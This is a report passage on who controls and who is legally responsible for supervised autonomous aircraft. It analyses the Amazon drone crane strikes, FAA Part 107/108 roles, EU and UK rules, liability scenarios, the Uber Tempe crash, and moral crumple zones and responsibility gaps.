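The supervisor probably had no chance of saving the first drone. Amazon's crews scanned for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday, so a crane that went up after the morning scan could stand in the drones' path for four hours without anyone reporting it. The planned route was at about 200 feet, and the crane reached 197 feet. Manual control would not have helped a supervisor who did not know the crane was there. The people who could have prevented the strike were those who decided how often to scan and what the drone should be able to detect in flight.

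Before the second drone hit the crane, several people had some of the information they needed. The crane operator had felt the first impact, stopped work and was still assessing what had happened when the next drone arrived. Nothing in the investigators' narrative indicates that the operator could quickly reach Amazon's control room. First responders arrived after both strikes, too late to pass on a warning.

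The investigators do not describe what Amazon's remote supervisor saw or did. But a drone that has hit a crane and caught fire normally stops reporting its position. If the live data stopped when the recording did, the supervisor had 7 minutes and 22 seconds to stop the second drone from taking off. For another 99 seconds after takeoff, a command to hold or return might have kept that drone away from the crane.

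A fleet pause ordered when the first drone vanished would therefore almost certainly have saved the second. Even after spending five minutes trying to restore contact, a supervisor would have had more than two minutes left to order the pause. The supervisor could have done so without knowing about the crane, because a drone disappearing on a route that another was about to fly was reason enough.

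Amazon might fairly reply that this is easier to see in hindsight. At first, a drone that has lost its link looks the same on the screen as one that has crashed, and pausing the service for every brief dropout could make it unworkable. But a drone that has only lost its link usually reconnects or arrives somewhere, so the longer the silence lasts, the more likely it is that the drone has crashed. The supervisor could also hold only the flights on the same route instead of the whole service. If losing a second drone is 100 times as bad as a ten-minute delay, the delay is worthwhile when it has more than a 1% chance of preventing that loss.

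The software could have applied that rule without a person. In their narrative, the investigators don't say whether Amazon had such a rule. Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries after the second strike and resumed them that Friday, after an internal review, according to Shepardson (2025), in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*. AOPA told the FAA that two crashes into the same obstacle within minutes pointed to a systemic problem. That seems right, since two separate faults would be a remarkable coincidence. Another Amazon drone has since hit power lines and a garage near Detroit, according to Betz (2026), in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*.

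### Control of one aircraft and control of the fleet

At Tolleson, the supervisor had almost no control over what happened to the first drone but could have had a great deal over what happened to the next. A crane stays in place, so the first loss is a warning about every later flight on that route, whereas a worn motor in one drone usually gives no information about the other forty-nine.

Control over the whole fleet becomes more useful as traffic grows. If drones had kept leaving every nine minutes and the crane had stayed up until noon, about 14 more would have flown the same route after the first strike. On a route ten times as busy, about 145 would have. A supervisor who paused launches after the first loss could have protected nearly all of them with one command. A supervisor's control over each single drone, though, tends to weaken as the fleet grows, because new problems have to wait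 while the supervisor handles earlier ones.

Faults in shared software or sensors call for the same kind of control, but often on a much longer timescale. Amazon stopped its commercial drone service in January 2025 out of concern that desert dust was interfering with the altitude sensors, and restarted it in April. Managers and engineers had months to find and fix the problem, and no one on shift had to diagnose a drone in flight.

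A mistaken fleet command, such as an unnecessary order to land, can also affect every aircraft. Pausing launches is much safer because it leaves the drones on their pads. This makes *h* in the formula above close to zero, so the supervisor's contribution is unlikely to be negative even if most pauses are unnecessary. The main drawback of a pause is late deliveries, which may matter a lot if the packages hold medicine.

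The pause is therefore probably the most useful command a supervisor of a large fleet has. It works only if the screen clearly shows when a drone has vanished and the person watching may stop launches without asking first. Under the roles proposed in Part 108, a company could let the flight coordinator pause the fleet or reserve that decision for the operations supervisor. If the coordinator has to find the operations supervisor and explain the problem, seven minutes could pass before the fleet is paused.

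## Who is responsible in law when a supervised aircraft fails

After a drone accident, investigators usually start with the person formally in command, even if that person could not have prevented it. But compensating the victim, losing a licence and going to prison are separate legal consequences that can fall on different people. The outcome depends partly on the country where the drone came down.

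### The pilot in command

Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, makes the pilot in command responsible for following the international rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", and gives that pilot final authority over the aircraft. The main US rule, 14 CFR 91.3, makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft's operation. eCFR's *§ 107.19 Remote pilot in command* has nearly the same wording for small drones. FAA guidance quoted in Rupprecht Law's *107.12 Requirement for a remote pilot certificate with a small UAS rating* compares the remote pilot to the pilot in command of a crewed aircraft.

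An aircraft's commander doesn't have to be the person flying it. The captain of Air France 447 was still in command during his rest break, while a co-pilot flew. But commanding 40 flights at once is new, and it fits badly with duties that apply to each flight separately. Under Part 91, the general US flight rules, a pilot in command must become familiar with all available information about a flight before it begins. If a supervisor has 40 drones in the air and each flight lasts half an hour, 80 flights begin every hour. That leaves 45 seconds to learn about each one, even if the supervisor spends no time watching the drones already flying. In practice, the software checks each flight, and instead of knowing the details, the supervisor mostly trusts that the software works.

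The remote pilot must also ensure that a small drone will pose no undue hazard if control is lost "for any reason". The hazard depends on the route, the number of motors and whether the drone has a parachute, so nobody can meet this duty by watching a screen. The company's engineers usually make these choices.

Giving the pilot final authority settles who decides in an emergency and lets the pilot refuse a flight that an employer wants. But a pilot can refuse an unsafe flight only if they know enough about it to see that it is unsafe.

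### One drone per pilot, with exceptions

The US default for small drones avoids the problem by forbidding anyone to act as remote pilot in command of more than one uncrewed aircraft at a time (Syfert, *14 C.F.R. § 107.35*). According to Rupprecht Law's *Section 107.35 Operation of multiple small unmanned aircraft*, the FAA adopted the rule in 2016 because a crew member's duties take a lot of concentration. The agency can waive the rule if the applicant shows that flying several drones would be safe.

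A remote pilot with an FAA waiver to fly several drones at once, such as a police pilot with a waiver for four, is as responsible for each drone as a pilot who flies only one. The FAA can waive only the provisions listed in 14 CFR 107.205, which include the limit of one drone per pilot but not the rule that makes the remote pilot directly responsible.

The FAA cannot waive the line-of-sight rule for anyone who carries other people's goods for payment, so delivery companies operate under Part 135, the rules for small airlines and charter companies. They receive exemptions from requirements that make little sense without anyone aboard. Drones over 55 pounds, such as large crop sprayers, can fly under a separate exemption power, section 44807 (DroneXL, 2025).

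Part 135 makes the company responsible for "operational control", the authority to start, conduct or end a flight. The pilot in command keeps the duties described above, so both can be at fault for the same accident. US aviation law also counts causing or authorising an aircraft's use as operating it, so a company cannot avoid an FAA fine just by blaming the pilot.

*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, by the trade association AUVSI, calls the present system a patchwork of waivers and exemptions that has limited growth. The patchwork also matters to an injured bystander, because the number of drones one person may lawfully supervise depends on the approval that the particular company received.

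### Part 108 gives the authority to a manager

The proposed Part 108 would drop the remote pilot in command and divide the role between an operations supervisor and a flight coordinator. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA as saying that the operations supervisor would be "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's uncrewed aircraft. The traditional rule uses almost the same phrase, but Part 108 would apply it to a manager instead of the person at the screen.

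The FAA argues that pilot certification does not suit the aircraft it expects to operate under the rule, because these aircraft will fly themselves and the pilot's role will keep shrinking. That argument is reasonable for hand-flying skills, but less so for the ability to recognise abnormal situations, which an examination could test.

There are good reasons to move responsibility to the company. Managers, not the remote supervisor, decide how many people to hire, which aircraft to buy and when to stop flying in bad weather. Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, describes the change as a shift from the individual pilot to "corporate accountability". Commercial UAV News considers it arguably the most significant change in the proposal.

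DroneUp, a drone company, "unequivocally opposes" the loss of the remote pilot role. It argues that the new titles are ambiguous and lack the rigour of roles such as chief pilot, which have kept people accountable for decades. At the least, it wants flight coordinators to have a more precise title and training based on the syllabus for helicopter-ambulance control centres.

DroneUp's argument mixes two issues, because a certificate shows that someone has passed a test, while a company can be accountable for an accident whether or not its employees hold one. The better reason to keep the certificate is that it gives an employee some independence. A pilot who refuses to take on another ten drones can point out that they could lose their own certificate. A flight coordinator would have no certificate, so they couldn't use that argument to resist a manager, and the FAA would have nothing to suspend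 after an accident.

The old and new systems may also coexist for some time. Nilsson explains that operators could still choose to fly under Part 107 or Part 91, and that existing waivers and exemptions would expire only after a transition period. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, objects that the proposal conflicts with existing operations under several other parts of the regulations. The same person could conceivably be the pilot in command of one drone and the flight coordinator of another, with different legal duties towards each.

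Congress gave the FAA 16 months from the proposal's publication on 7 August 2025 to issue the final rule. The FAA had not issued it by 3 December 2026, four days before the deadline. Ryan reports that the White House office that reviews regulations has had the draft since 10 July. The FAA missed its September 2024 deadline for the proposal by almost eleven months. If it misses this one too, the current rules will stay in force.

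The proposal attracted more than a million comments, according to the Federal Register's record of the notice (FAA, 2025). In January 2026 the agency asked for more comments in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, but only about right of way and the signals aircraft use to make themselves visible to each other. The narrow scope of that request is weak evidence that the FAA was not rethinking the two new roles.

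### How many aircraft would be too many?

Part 108 sets no single maximum ratio of aircraft to flight coordinators. Under proposed section 108.210(b), a flight coordinator could have only as many aircraft as they can manage safely, which Nilsson reads as covering normal and emergency conditions. This duty would apply in addition to the ratio in the manufacturer's manual.

Nilsson paraphrases the duty in two ways. In one, coordinators "must not be assigned" too many aircraft, which puts the duty on the company. In the other, no coordinator "may manage" too many, so an employee would break the law by accepting such a shift. The first is far better because the employee has little power over staffing.

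The phrase "emergency conditions" is harder to interpret. If it means one emergency at a time, 40 aircraft may well be safe, but if it means any combination of emergencies, even two are too many, because both could fail at once. A sensible reading lies between these and has to involve probability. In the earlier queueing example, each drone needs three minutes of attention every 50 flight hours. With 40 drones, the supervisor is busy 4% of the time, so one call in 25 has to wait. If regulators accepted a wait for only one call in 100, the limit would be ten drones. The limit therefore depends on how much risk the regulator accepts.

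The ratio in the manual won't necessarily settle who is responsible. A manufacturer might test its aircraft in good weather and publish a limit of 50 aircraft per coordinator. On a gusty afternoon, when calls come three times as often, a coordinator might safely manage only 15. A company that assigned 40 would be within the manual's limit but in breach of the general duty. Companies will probably treat the published number as permission, since it is much easier to check than a judgement about safety.

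The manufacturer is not always independent of the operator. Wing and Zipline design the aircraft they fly, so each would write a manual for itself. According to Pilot Institute, manufacturers would declare that their aircraft comply with accepted standards, and the FAA would then accept the declaration. Whether the ratio means anything will depend on what evidence those standards require.

The FAA's planned limits on fleet size also leave open how many coordinators must watch a company's aircraft. The agency plans to give permits to lower-risk operations and certificates to higher-risk ones. According to Pilot Institute, a permit would cover up to 100 aircraft for deliveries, 25 for aerial surveys and 10 for farming, while certificates would often have no cap.

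The same person could be on duty for up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week. Those limits may prevent extreme exhaustion, but they do little to prevent missed faults, because attention in monitoring experiments often declined within the first half hour.

### The EU, Canada and the UK

European law comes closest to a test of whether the supervisor has real control. The EU's basic aviation regulation, 2018/1139, defines the remote pilot of an automatic flight as someone who monitors its course while "remaining able to intervene and change the course at any time". Under the drone rules in Regulation 2019/947, an operation is autonomous if the remote pilot cannot intervene. For each flight in the "specific" category, which covers medium-risk operations, the company must either designate a remote pilot or, if the flight is autonomous, allocate the pilot's responsibilities properly among its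 staff.

Regulators would probably say that a supervisor who is busy with one drone is still able to intervene in another, because they can click on it. The definition seems to concern how the aircraft is built, not how busy its pilot is. If regulators counted supervisors as able to intervene only when they had time to do so, many flights would change from piloted to autonomous whenever their supervisor was busy for longer than the time budget. The company would then have to show who else was responsible for those flights. That would be a better rule than the present one, though inspectors would find it difficult to enforce.

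Canada's regulations let one pilot fly up to five drones from one control station if the system is designed for it, and require special permission for more. Since November 2025, Canada has also allowed some routine flights beyond line of sight without individual approval. These flights need both a certificated pilot and a certificated operator with an accountable executive, so Canada has added corporate responsibility without removing the pilot's.

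The UK kept the EU's drone rules in its own law after Brexit. For flights under one of its standard authorisations, the UK's Civil Aviation Authority requires the operator to designate a competent remote pilot for each flight and use aircraft designed so that a failure won't cause a death. The aircraft requirement is a useful counterpart to the American duty to ensure safety "for any reason" because it falls on the operator, a company that can choose a different aircraft.

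British law has gone further on self-driving cars. Proposals by the Law Commission of England and Wales and its Scottish counterpart led to the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. Under the Act, the person in the driving seat of an authorised self-driving car is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. This immunity can end once the car has asked them to take over and given them time to do so. A car with no one in the driving seat needs a licensed operator to oversee its journeys.

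The Law Commission's project on aviation autonomy takes up similar questions for drones and air taxis. The immunity for the person in charge of a self-driving car would be worth copying. A remote supervisor could then be legally responsible for an aircraft only after it had signalled for help and the supervisor had a fair chance to respond. However, the person in the car has only one vehicle to attend to. For a supervisor of 40 drones, a fair chance would also have to depend on whether another drone had signalled first.

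### One drone out of forty

Suppose one supervisor is watching 40 delivery drones at a company whose manual allows 50. Drone A reports a low battery, with five minutes of power left, and the supervisor spends three minutes finding it a place to land. Thirty seconds into this, drone B reports a failing motor and can stay up for only two more minutes. The screen shows both alerts in the same red and doesn't indicate which is more urgent, and the supervisor decides to finish with A first. Half a minute before the supervisor is free, drone B comes down by itself on a pavement and breaks a pedestrian's leg. A supervisor who had opened B's alert at once could have sent the drone to an empty sports field.

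Where it exists, strict liability for damage on the ground is the simplest route to compensation for an injured pedestrian. Under section 76 of Britain's Civil Aviation Act 1982, the owner of an aircraft in flight must pay for injury or damage it causes on the ground, without proof of negligence. The main exception is harm that the victim's own negligence caused or contributed to. German law makes the aircraft's keeper strictly liable too, but only up to a limit, which is roughly a million dollars for an aircraft as light as a delivery drone. In either country, the pedestrian could probably recover the cost of a broken leg without anyone examining what the supervisor did.

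Most US states require people injured on the ground by an aircraft to prove fault, but a few, including New Jersey, still make the aircraft's owner absolutely liable. The same accident could therefore lead to almost automatic payment in Newark but a long dispute in Dallas over whether the supervisors' screens and staffing were adequate.

**Negligence** means failing to take reasonable care and causing harm as a result. The pedestrian's lawyer would argue that the supervisor should have opened B's alert when it sounded, which would have taken seconds. The defence would reply that drone A was in real danger, that the screen did not rank the alerts by priority, and that interrupting one emergency to look at another is also risky. The standard is what a reasonable supervisor would have done at that desk, and this supervisor would have a fairly good case.

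An employer normally has to pay for an employee's negligence at work, which lawyers call vicarious liability. This matters to an injured pedestrian because the supervisor probably couldn't afford the damages. But vicarious liability applies only if the supervisor was negligent. If the court finds that the supervisor took reasonable care, the pedestrian would have to show that the company itself was negligent in how it designed or staffed the job.

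In a famous American case from 1947, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, Judge Learned Hand suggested a way to think about such claims. A barge had broken loose while its attendant was away, and the court had to decide whether the owner should have had someone aboard. Hand wrote that the owner had a duty to take a precaution if its burden, *B*, was less than the probability of an accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

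$$B < P \times L$$

The rates in the queueing example, along with some further invented numbers, show how this might work for the drone company. The desk operates 12 hours a day, or 4,380 hours a year, and gets 0.8 calls an hour. That makes about 3,500 calls a year, of which 4%, or 140, have to wait. If one in 100 of those waiting calls is too dangerous to delay, there are 1.4 such calls a year. If one in 20 of these leads to an injury, and the average injury costs $500,000, the expected loss is about $35,000 a year.

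A second supervisor at every desk would cost about $200,000 a year per desk at Zipline's advertised wage, far more than the expected loss. On these figures, the company was not negligent in assigning only one person to each desk. But one backup supervisor for every ten desks would cost about $20,000 a year per desk and prevent nearly all of these waits. A display that sorted alerts by the time remaining might be even cheaper. The company should have provided the backup supervisor, the display or both, so the pedestrian has a good claim against it even if the supervisor did nothing wrong.

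Courts seldom do this calculation so explicitly, and the result depends heavily on the invented numbers. If only one waiting call in 1,000 were dangerous, the expected loss would fall to $3,500 and the backup would no longer be worth its cost. Still, a company with good records could hardly call the accident unforeseeable, because it could have predicted how often one drone would need help while its supervisor was busy with another.

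Complying with the manual's limit of 50 would help the company, but in most US courts it would not be a complete defence. If section 108.210(b) becomes law, breaching it could count strongly against the company, and some states treat the breach of a safety rule as negligence in itself. But US courts disagree about how far federal aviation rules replace state standards of care.

**Product liability** falls on the manufacturer. Here the defect might be the display that showed both alerts in the same colour, or the landing software that chose a pavement when a field was within reach. It might also be the manual, if 50 drones were more than anyone could supervise with that display.

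In the EU, Directive 2024/2853 makes claims against manufacturers for defective products easier from 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers responsible for updates they control. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. It can also presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, or if the product broke mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may need to show only that a defect was likely.

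Under the directive, if a defect and another person's mistake together cause an injury, the manufacturer remains liable to the victim for the whole of it. A drone maker therefore couldn't reduce the pedestrian's compensation by arguing that the supervisor should have stepped in, though it could try to recover part of the money from the company afterwards. The directive covers only products that reach the market after 9 December, so drones already in service stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such express rules on software.

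Pedestrians who have to prove fault or a defect need the flight data. According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would require manufacturers to keep their records of it for at least two years. In New York, a person has three years to sue for an ordinary injury, so someone who waits until the third year might find that the manufacturer has lawfully deleted the best evidence.

The regulator decides whether to sanction a licence, and a sanction brings the pedestrian no money. Under the current rules, the supervisor is the pilot in command, and the reporting rule in the eCFR requires them to report a serious injury to the FAA within ten days. The FAA could then suspend or revoke the pilot's certificate for careless operation. Under Part 108, the operator would make the report, and the FAA's main sanction would be to suspend or revoke the company's permit or certificate. That could stop the whole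 fleet, which gives the company a strong reason to staff its desks properly, but the FAA may hesitate to impose such a severe penalty over one broken leg.

**Criminal liability** usually requires more than an ordinary mistake. American offences such as reckless endangerment require a person to have consciously ignored a serious risk, and this supervisor was trying to prevent a crash. Britain has a lower threshold, because its Air Navigation Order makes it an offence to cause or permit an aircraft to endanger someone through recklessness or negligence. Managers who knew that the desk was understaffed could be liable for permitting the danger. If the pedestrian had died, the company could also be charged with corporate manslaughter, but only if the way senior managers organised the work was a substantial part of a gross failure.

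In this case, the company or its insurer probably pays, the manufacturer may have to share the cost, and nobody goes to prison. Changing one fact can alter the outcome considerably.

| Changed fact | Who probably pays | Who may face a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor was watching a film | The company, for its employee's negligence | The supervisor, and the company if managers tolerated it |
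| The company assigned 60 drones, above the manual's limit | The company, for its own negligence | The company, and perhaps the operations supervisor |
| Managers had ignored written warnings about waiting alerts | The company, possibly with punitive damages in the US | The company and those managers |
| Drone B never raised an alert | The manufacturer, or the owner under strict liability | Perhaps nobody, unless someone hid a known fault |
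| A freak gust brought B down, and nobody was at fault | The owner under strict liability; otherwise the pedestrian bears the loss | Nobody |

The case in the last row is the strongest argument for strict liability. The company chose to fly over the pavement and earned money from it, while the pedestrian had no say and may not have known the drone was there. It is fairer for the company to insure against freak accidents than to leave the pedestrian with the bill. Strict liability also removes the need to find a person at fault, so the victim has less reason to blame the supervisor.

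A weakness of strict liability is that the company pays the same amount for an accident however well it supervised its drones, so the payment doesn't show whether the supervision was real. The company still has a financial reason to reduce accidents, but it may decide that better software does this more cheaply than giving each supervisor fewer drones. That may be the right decision for safety, even if it leaves the supervisor's role nominal.

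### Does an impossible duty excuse?

In the original case, the supervisor could have saved both drones by dealing with B first. If each drone had instead needed two minutes of the supervisor's time and had only two minutes left, nobody at that desk could have saved both.

Impossibility is a strong defence against criminal liability. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have based their own law on, allows punishment for an omission only if the person was physically capable of the missing act. A supervisor who could rescue only one drone did not commit a crime by failing to rescue a second. Most negligence claims against the supervisor would also fail, because reasonable care can't require more than a person can do.

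The regulations are stricter. The pilot must ensure that a drone poses no undue hazard "for any reason", with no exception for being busy. The FAA could therefore find a violation even if the pilot could not have prevented the accident, although it may choose not to punish it. Pilots may break rules in an emergency, but that doesn't help a pilot who ran out of time.

The excuse may also fail if the supervisor, like the drunk driver in the tracing argument, created the impossible situation. A supervisor might be at fault for starting a shift with 40 drones while knowing from experience that 20 were too many. This is a fair argument against a senior pilot with real power to refuse, but a much weaker one against a new flight coordinator with a few hours of training and a manual that allows 50 drones.

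The company cannot easily use the excuse. Its managers chose the ratio of aircraft to supervisors, the display and the number of people on shift months before the two drones failed. Two simultaneous emergencies may be impossible for one supervisor to handle, but the company could have provided a second supervisor or aircraft that can land safely without one. Its best defence is that such a coincidence was too rare to justify the cost, and it would need figures like those above to support that claim.

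Without strict liability, clearing the supervisor of negligence can weaken the pedestrian's case, because it also defeats the claim that the employer must pay for the supervisor's mistake. The pedestrian must then prove that the company itself was negligent in its staffing or design. This requires internal records and expert witnesses, and costs far more than showing that one person missed an alarm. A pedestrian's lawyer with limited money therefore has a reason to blame the supervisor, even when the company's decisions did more to cause the accident.

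## Blame without control

Reporters, police and employers, like lawyers, look first at whoever was nearest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019) uses the title phrase for a person who takes the blame for a system over which they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and Elish argues that the human operator of a highly automated system can similarly absorb the blame and protect the technology's reputation.

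### Operators who took the blame

One of Elish's main cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and the reactor's cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct display of the reactor's water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. Over a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed "human error" in a front-page headline.

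Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that this explanation leaves out the designers who gave them misleading instruments and the managers who had ignored weeks of trouble with clogged filters. She makes a similar point about Air France 447. Airbus already knew that ice could block the speed probes on that model and had begun to replace them, but not yet on that aircraft. Under the certification rules, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so if the handover then goes badly, only the pilot can count as having failed.

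Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Newspapers blamed the computer. By the time the accidents became public, almost two years after the first overdose, investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have seen that anything was wrong. Elish therefore expects crumple zones mainly after sudden, well-publicised accidents in which the operator seems to have had a chance to act.

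These few cases were hand-picked, so they can't show how common the pattern is. The operators also had some control, which is why Elish calls it limited. But a remote supervisor of many aircraft fits her description well. A drone crash on a busy street is sudden and public, and the control-room log may show an alert that one named person did not answer in time. Elish quotes the rule that makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, and observes that one person is still held responsible even though control is now spread across many people and machines.

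Raising the supervision ratio increases the number of accidents the supervisor must answer for. Suppose again that the software leaves one emergency unresolved per 10,000 flight hours and the supervisor saves 51% of those aircraft. Someone who supervises one drone for 2,000 hours a year will lose one about every ten years. Someone who supervises fifty at the same success rate will lose one about every ten working weeks. The risk to the public per delivery is unchanged, but the supervisor has fifty times as many crashes to explain, presumably for similar pay.

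### Six seconds in Tempe

The best-known prosecution of someone who supervised an autonomous vehicle followed a crash in Tempe, Arizona. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

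| Seconds before impact | The software | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classes her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Plans to steer around an unknown object | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
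| About 1 | Braking still suppressed | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet intervened |
| 0.02 | Disengages as the driver takes the wheel | Starts to steer, at 39 mph |

The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software couldn't predict her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions and treated her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

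Uber's engineers had added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard. The software didn't alert the driver when that second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision, not if it could only soften it. Uber was relying on the driver in the emergencies that the software handled worst.

### What Uber had removed

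The test car was a Volvo with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled both whenever its software was driving, because Uber's and Volvo's radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. Its automatic braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, compared with 0.2 seconds in the real crash. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but an independent track test also found that the standard car either avoided a dummy pedestrian or slowed substantially.

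Uber had also cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. Until autumn 2017, one person watched the road and the other made notes on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. In m:N notation, it went from 2:1 to 1:1, for much the same reason that drone companies want to go from 1:1 to 1:50.

A camera faced the driver, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. The checks they did make caught 18 drivers violating the ban on phone use in less than a year. Even so, the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations also served as safety manager.

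### One prosecution

Vasquez looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. According to Fox News, her lawyers said she was looking at Uber's staff messaging app while the show played. The camera did not show the phone, so the recording cannot confirm what she was looking at. If her lawyers were right, her employer's app contributed to the distraction.

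She told police that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). But a police officer driving the same car slowly there at night could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away.

Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Smart Cities Dive. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. In September 2020, prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. Maricopa County Superior Court's *Sentencing Order* (2023) also made her liable for the economic losses of all victims but did not set an amount.

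The NTSB, which does not assign legal fault, named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. It also described her long distraction as "a typical effect of automation complacency" and wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. It is a little odd to call a typical human response the cause and the company's failure to plan for it a contributing factor. If most people in that seat would eventually do the same, replacing the driver would not have made the next test much safer.

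### Where the comparison with drones fails

Vasquez could have done her job. She didn't need to respond instantly, so the question in the Arizona State Law Journal of whether anyone reasonably could have doesn't apply. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The lower figure looks slightly strict. It allows 1.9 seconds from the point where the car left the last bend, 243 feet away, but full braking from 44 mph takes only about 70 feet, so the driver probably had closer to 2.7 seconds.

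She also had only one vehicle to supervise, with a direct view of the road and a brake pedal under her foot. She had been at the wheel for about 45 minutes, and streaming a show at work is a choice, unlike a wandering mind. A supervisor with 40 drones may do everything right and still be busy with one when another fails.

Tempe is therefore a weak example of blame without control and a much better example of unequal blame. Several people at Uber had as much control over the outcome as Vasquez did, and more time to think about it, but only she faced a criminal charge. Elish's argument doesn't require the operator to be innocent, since it can be unfair to blame only the driver even when she deserves blame for being careless.

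A drone supervisor would have a better defence than Vasquez but might fare no better. Control-room recordings could show the supervisor looking away from drone B as clearly as Uber's camera showed Vasquez looking down, but they would show much less clearly that nobody could have watched all 40 drones.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that the result in Tempe reflected more than the judgment of one prosecutor's office. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had two drivers who shared control, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, people blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less.

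The first result counts against a simple version of Elish's theory, because people do blame a machine when it alone is clearly at fault. Liu and Du (2022) found that people judged a crash more harshly when automation caused it than when a human caused the same crash. The human bears more of the blame mainly when both have failed. This is the usual situation in supervised automation, where the software goes wrong first and the supervisor then doesn't correct it.

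Whether people blame a drone supervisor may therefore depend on whether they count a missed rescue as a mistake. If they do, they will see two failures and blame the software less. If they learn that the supervisor was saving another drone at the time, they may see only one. The drivers in the experiment had only one car to watch, so the experiment doesn't show how much people would accept the other 39 aircraft as an excuse.

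Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, argues in the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* that if the public and perhaps the courts blame the technology too little, lawsuits won't put enough pressure on manufacturers. He says governments may then have to set safety standards directly. This seems right, although judgements about short written stories are only a rough guide to what jurors decide after weeks of evidence.

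### When nobody seems responsible

Many philosophers have worried about the opposite problem, that an autonomous machine may do harm for which nobody is responsible. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. He argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory changes its own rules of behaviour, so eventually neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control it. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

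Robert Sparrow (2007) applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons, considering in turn who could be held responsible for a death. The programmers may have warned everyone that the weapon could make its own choices, and the commander's orders do not determine those choices. Punishing the machine would be pointless because it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death.

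The argument applies less well to delivery drones. Their software could in principle learn in flight, but a company can instead release a fixed version that it has tested. Engineers still can't foresee every failure, but they can estimate how often failures will happen, which is usually enough to make them responsible for taking precautions.

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci (2021) argue that there are at least four gaps, and that gaps can also arise with machines that don't learn. This report adds the drone examples.

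| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame or punishment | A drone injures someone although everybody took reasonable care |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in the outcome | The supervisor can't say why the drone chose the pavement |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A regulator approved 1:50 on the manufacturer's word and can't justify the number |
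| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able to do it | Engineers expect the supervisor to catch a fault, and the supervisor expects the software to |

The gap in culpability may matter least for drones, though it gets most of the attention, because a company can compensate an injured pedestrian without anyone being guilty. The gap in active responsibility is more dangerous because it exists before a crash and makes one more likely. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci want designers to close all four gaps by building systems to meet the conditions for meaningful human control, such as tracing. They doubt that a new law or a clearer display would be enough by itself.

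Other philosophers deny that there is a gap, or that it matters much. Johannes Himmelreich (2019) argues, against Sparrow, that the commander controls whether the weapon does any harm, because the commander decides whether to send it. On this view, the managers who launch a drone service over a city are responsible for its crashes even if they can't predict any particular one. The argument doesn't fully excuse the supervisor, who can also stop launches, though the supervisor didn't choose the number of aircraft.

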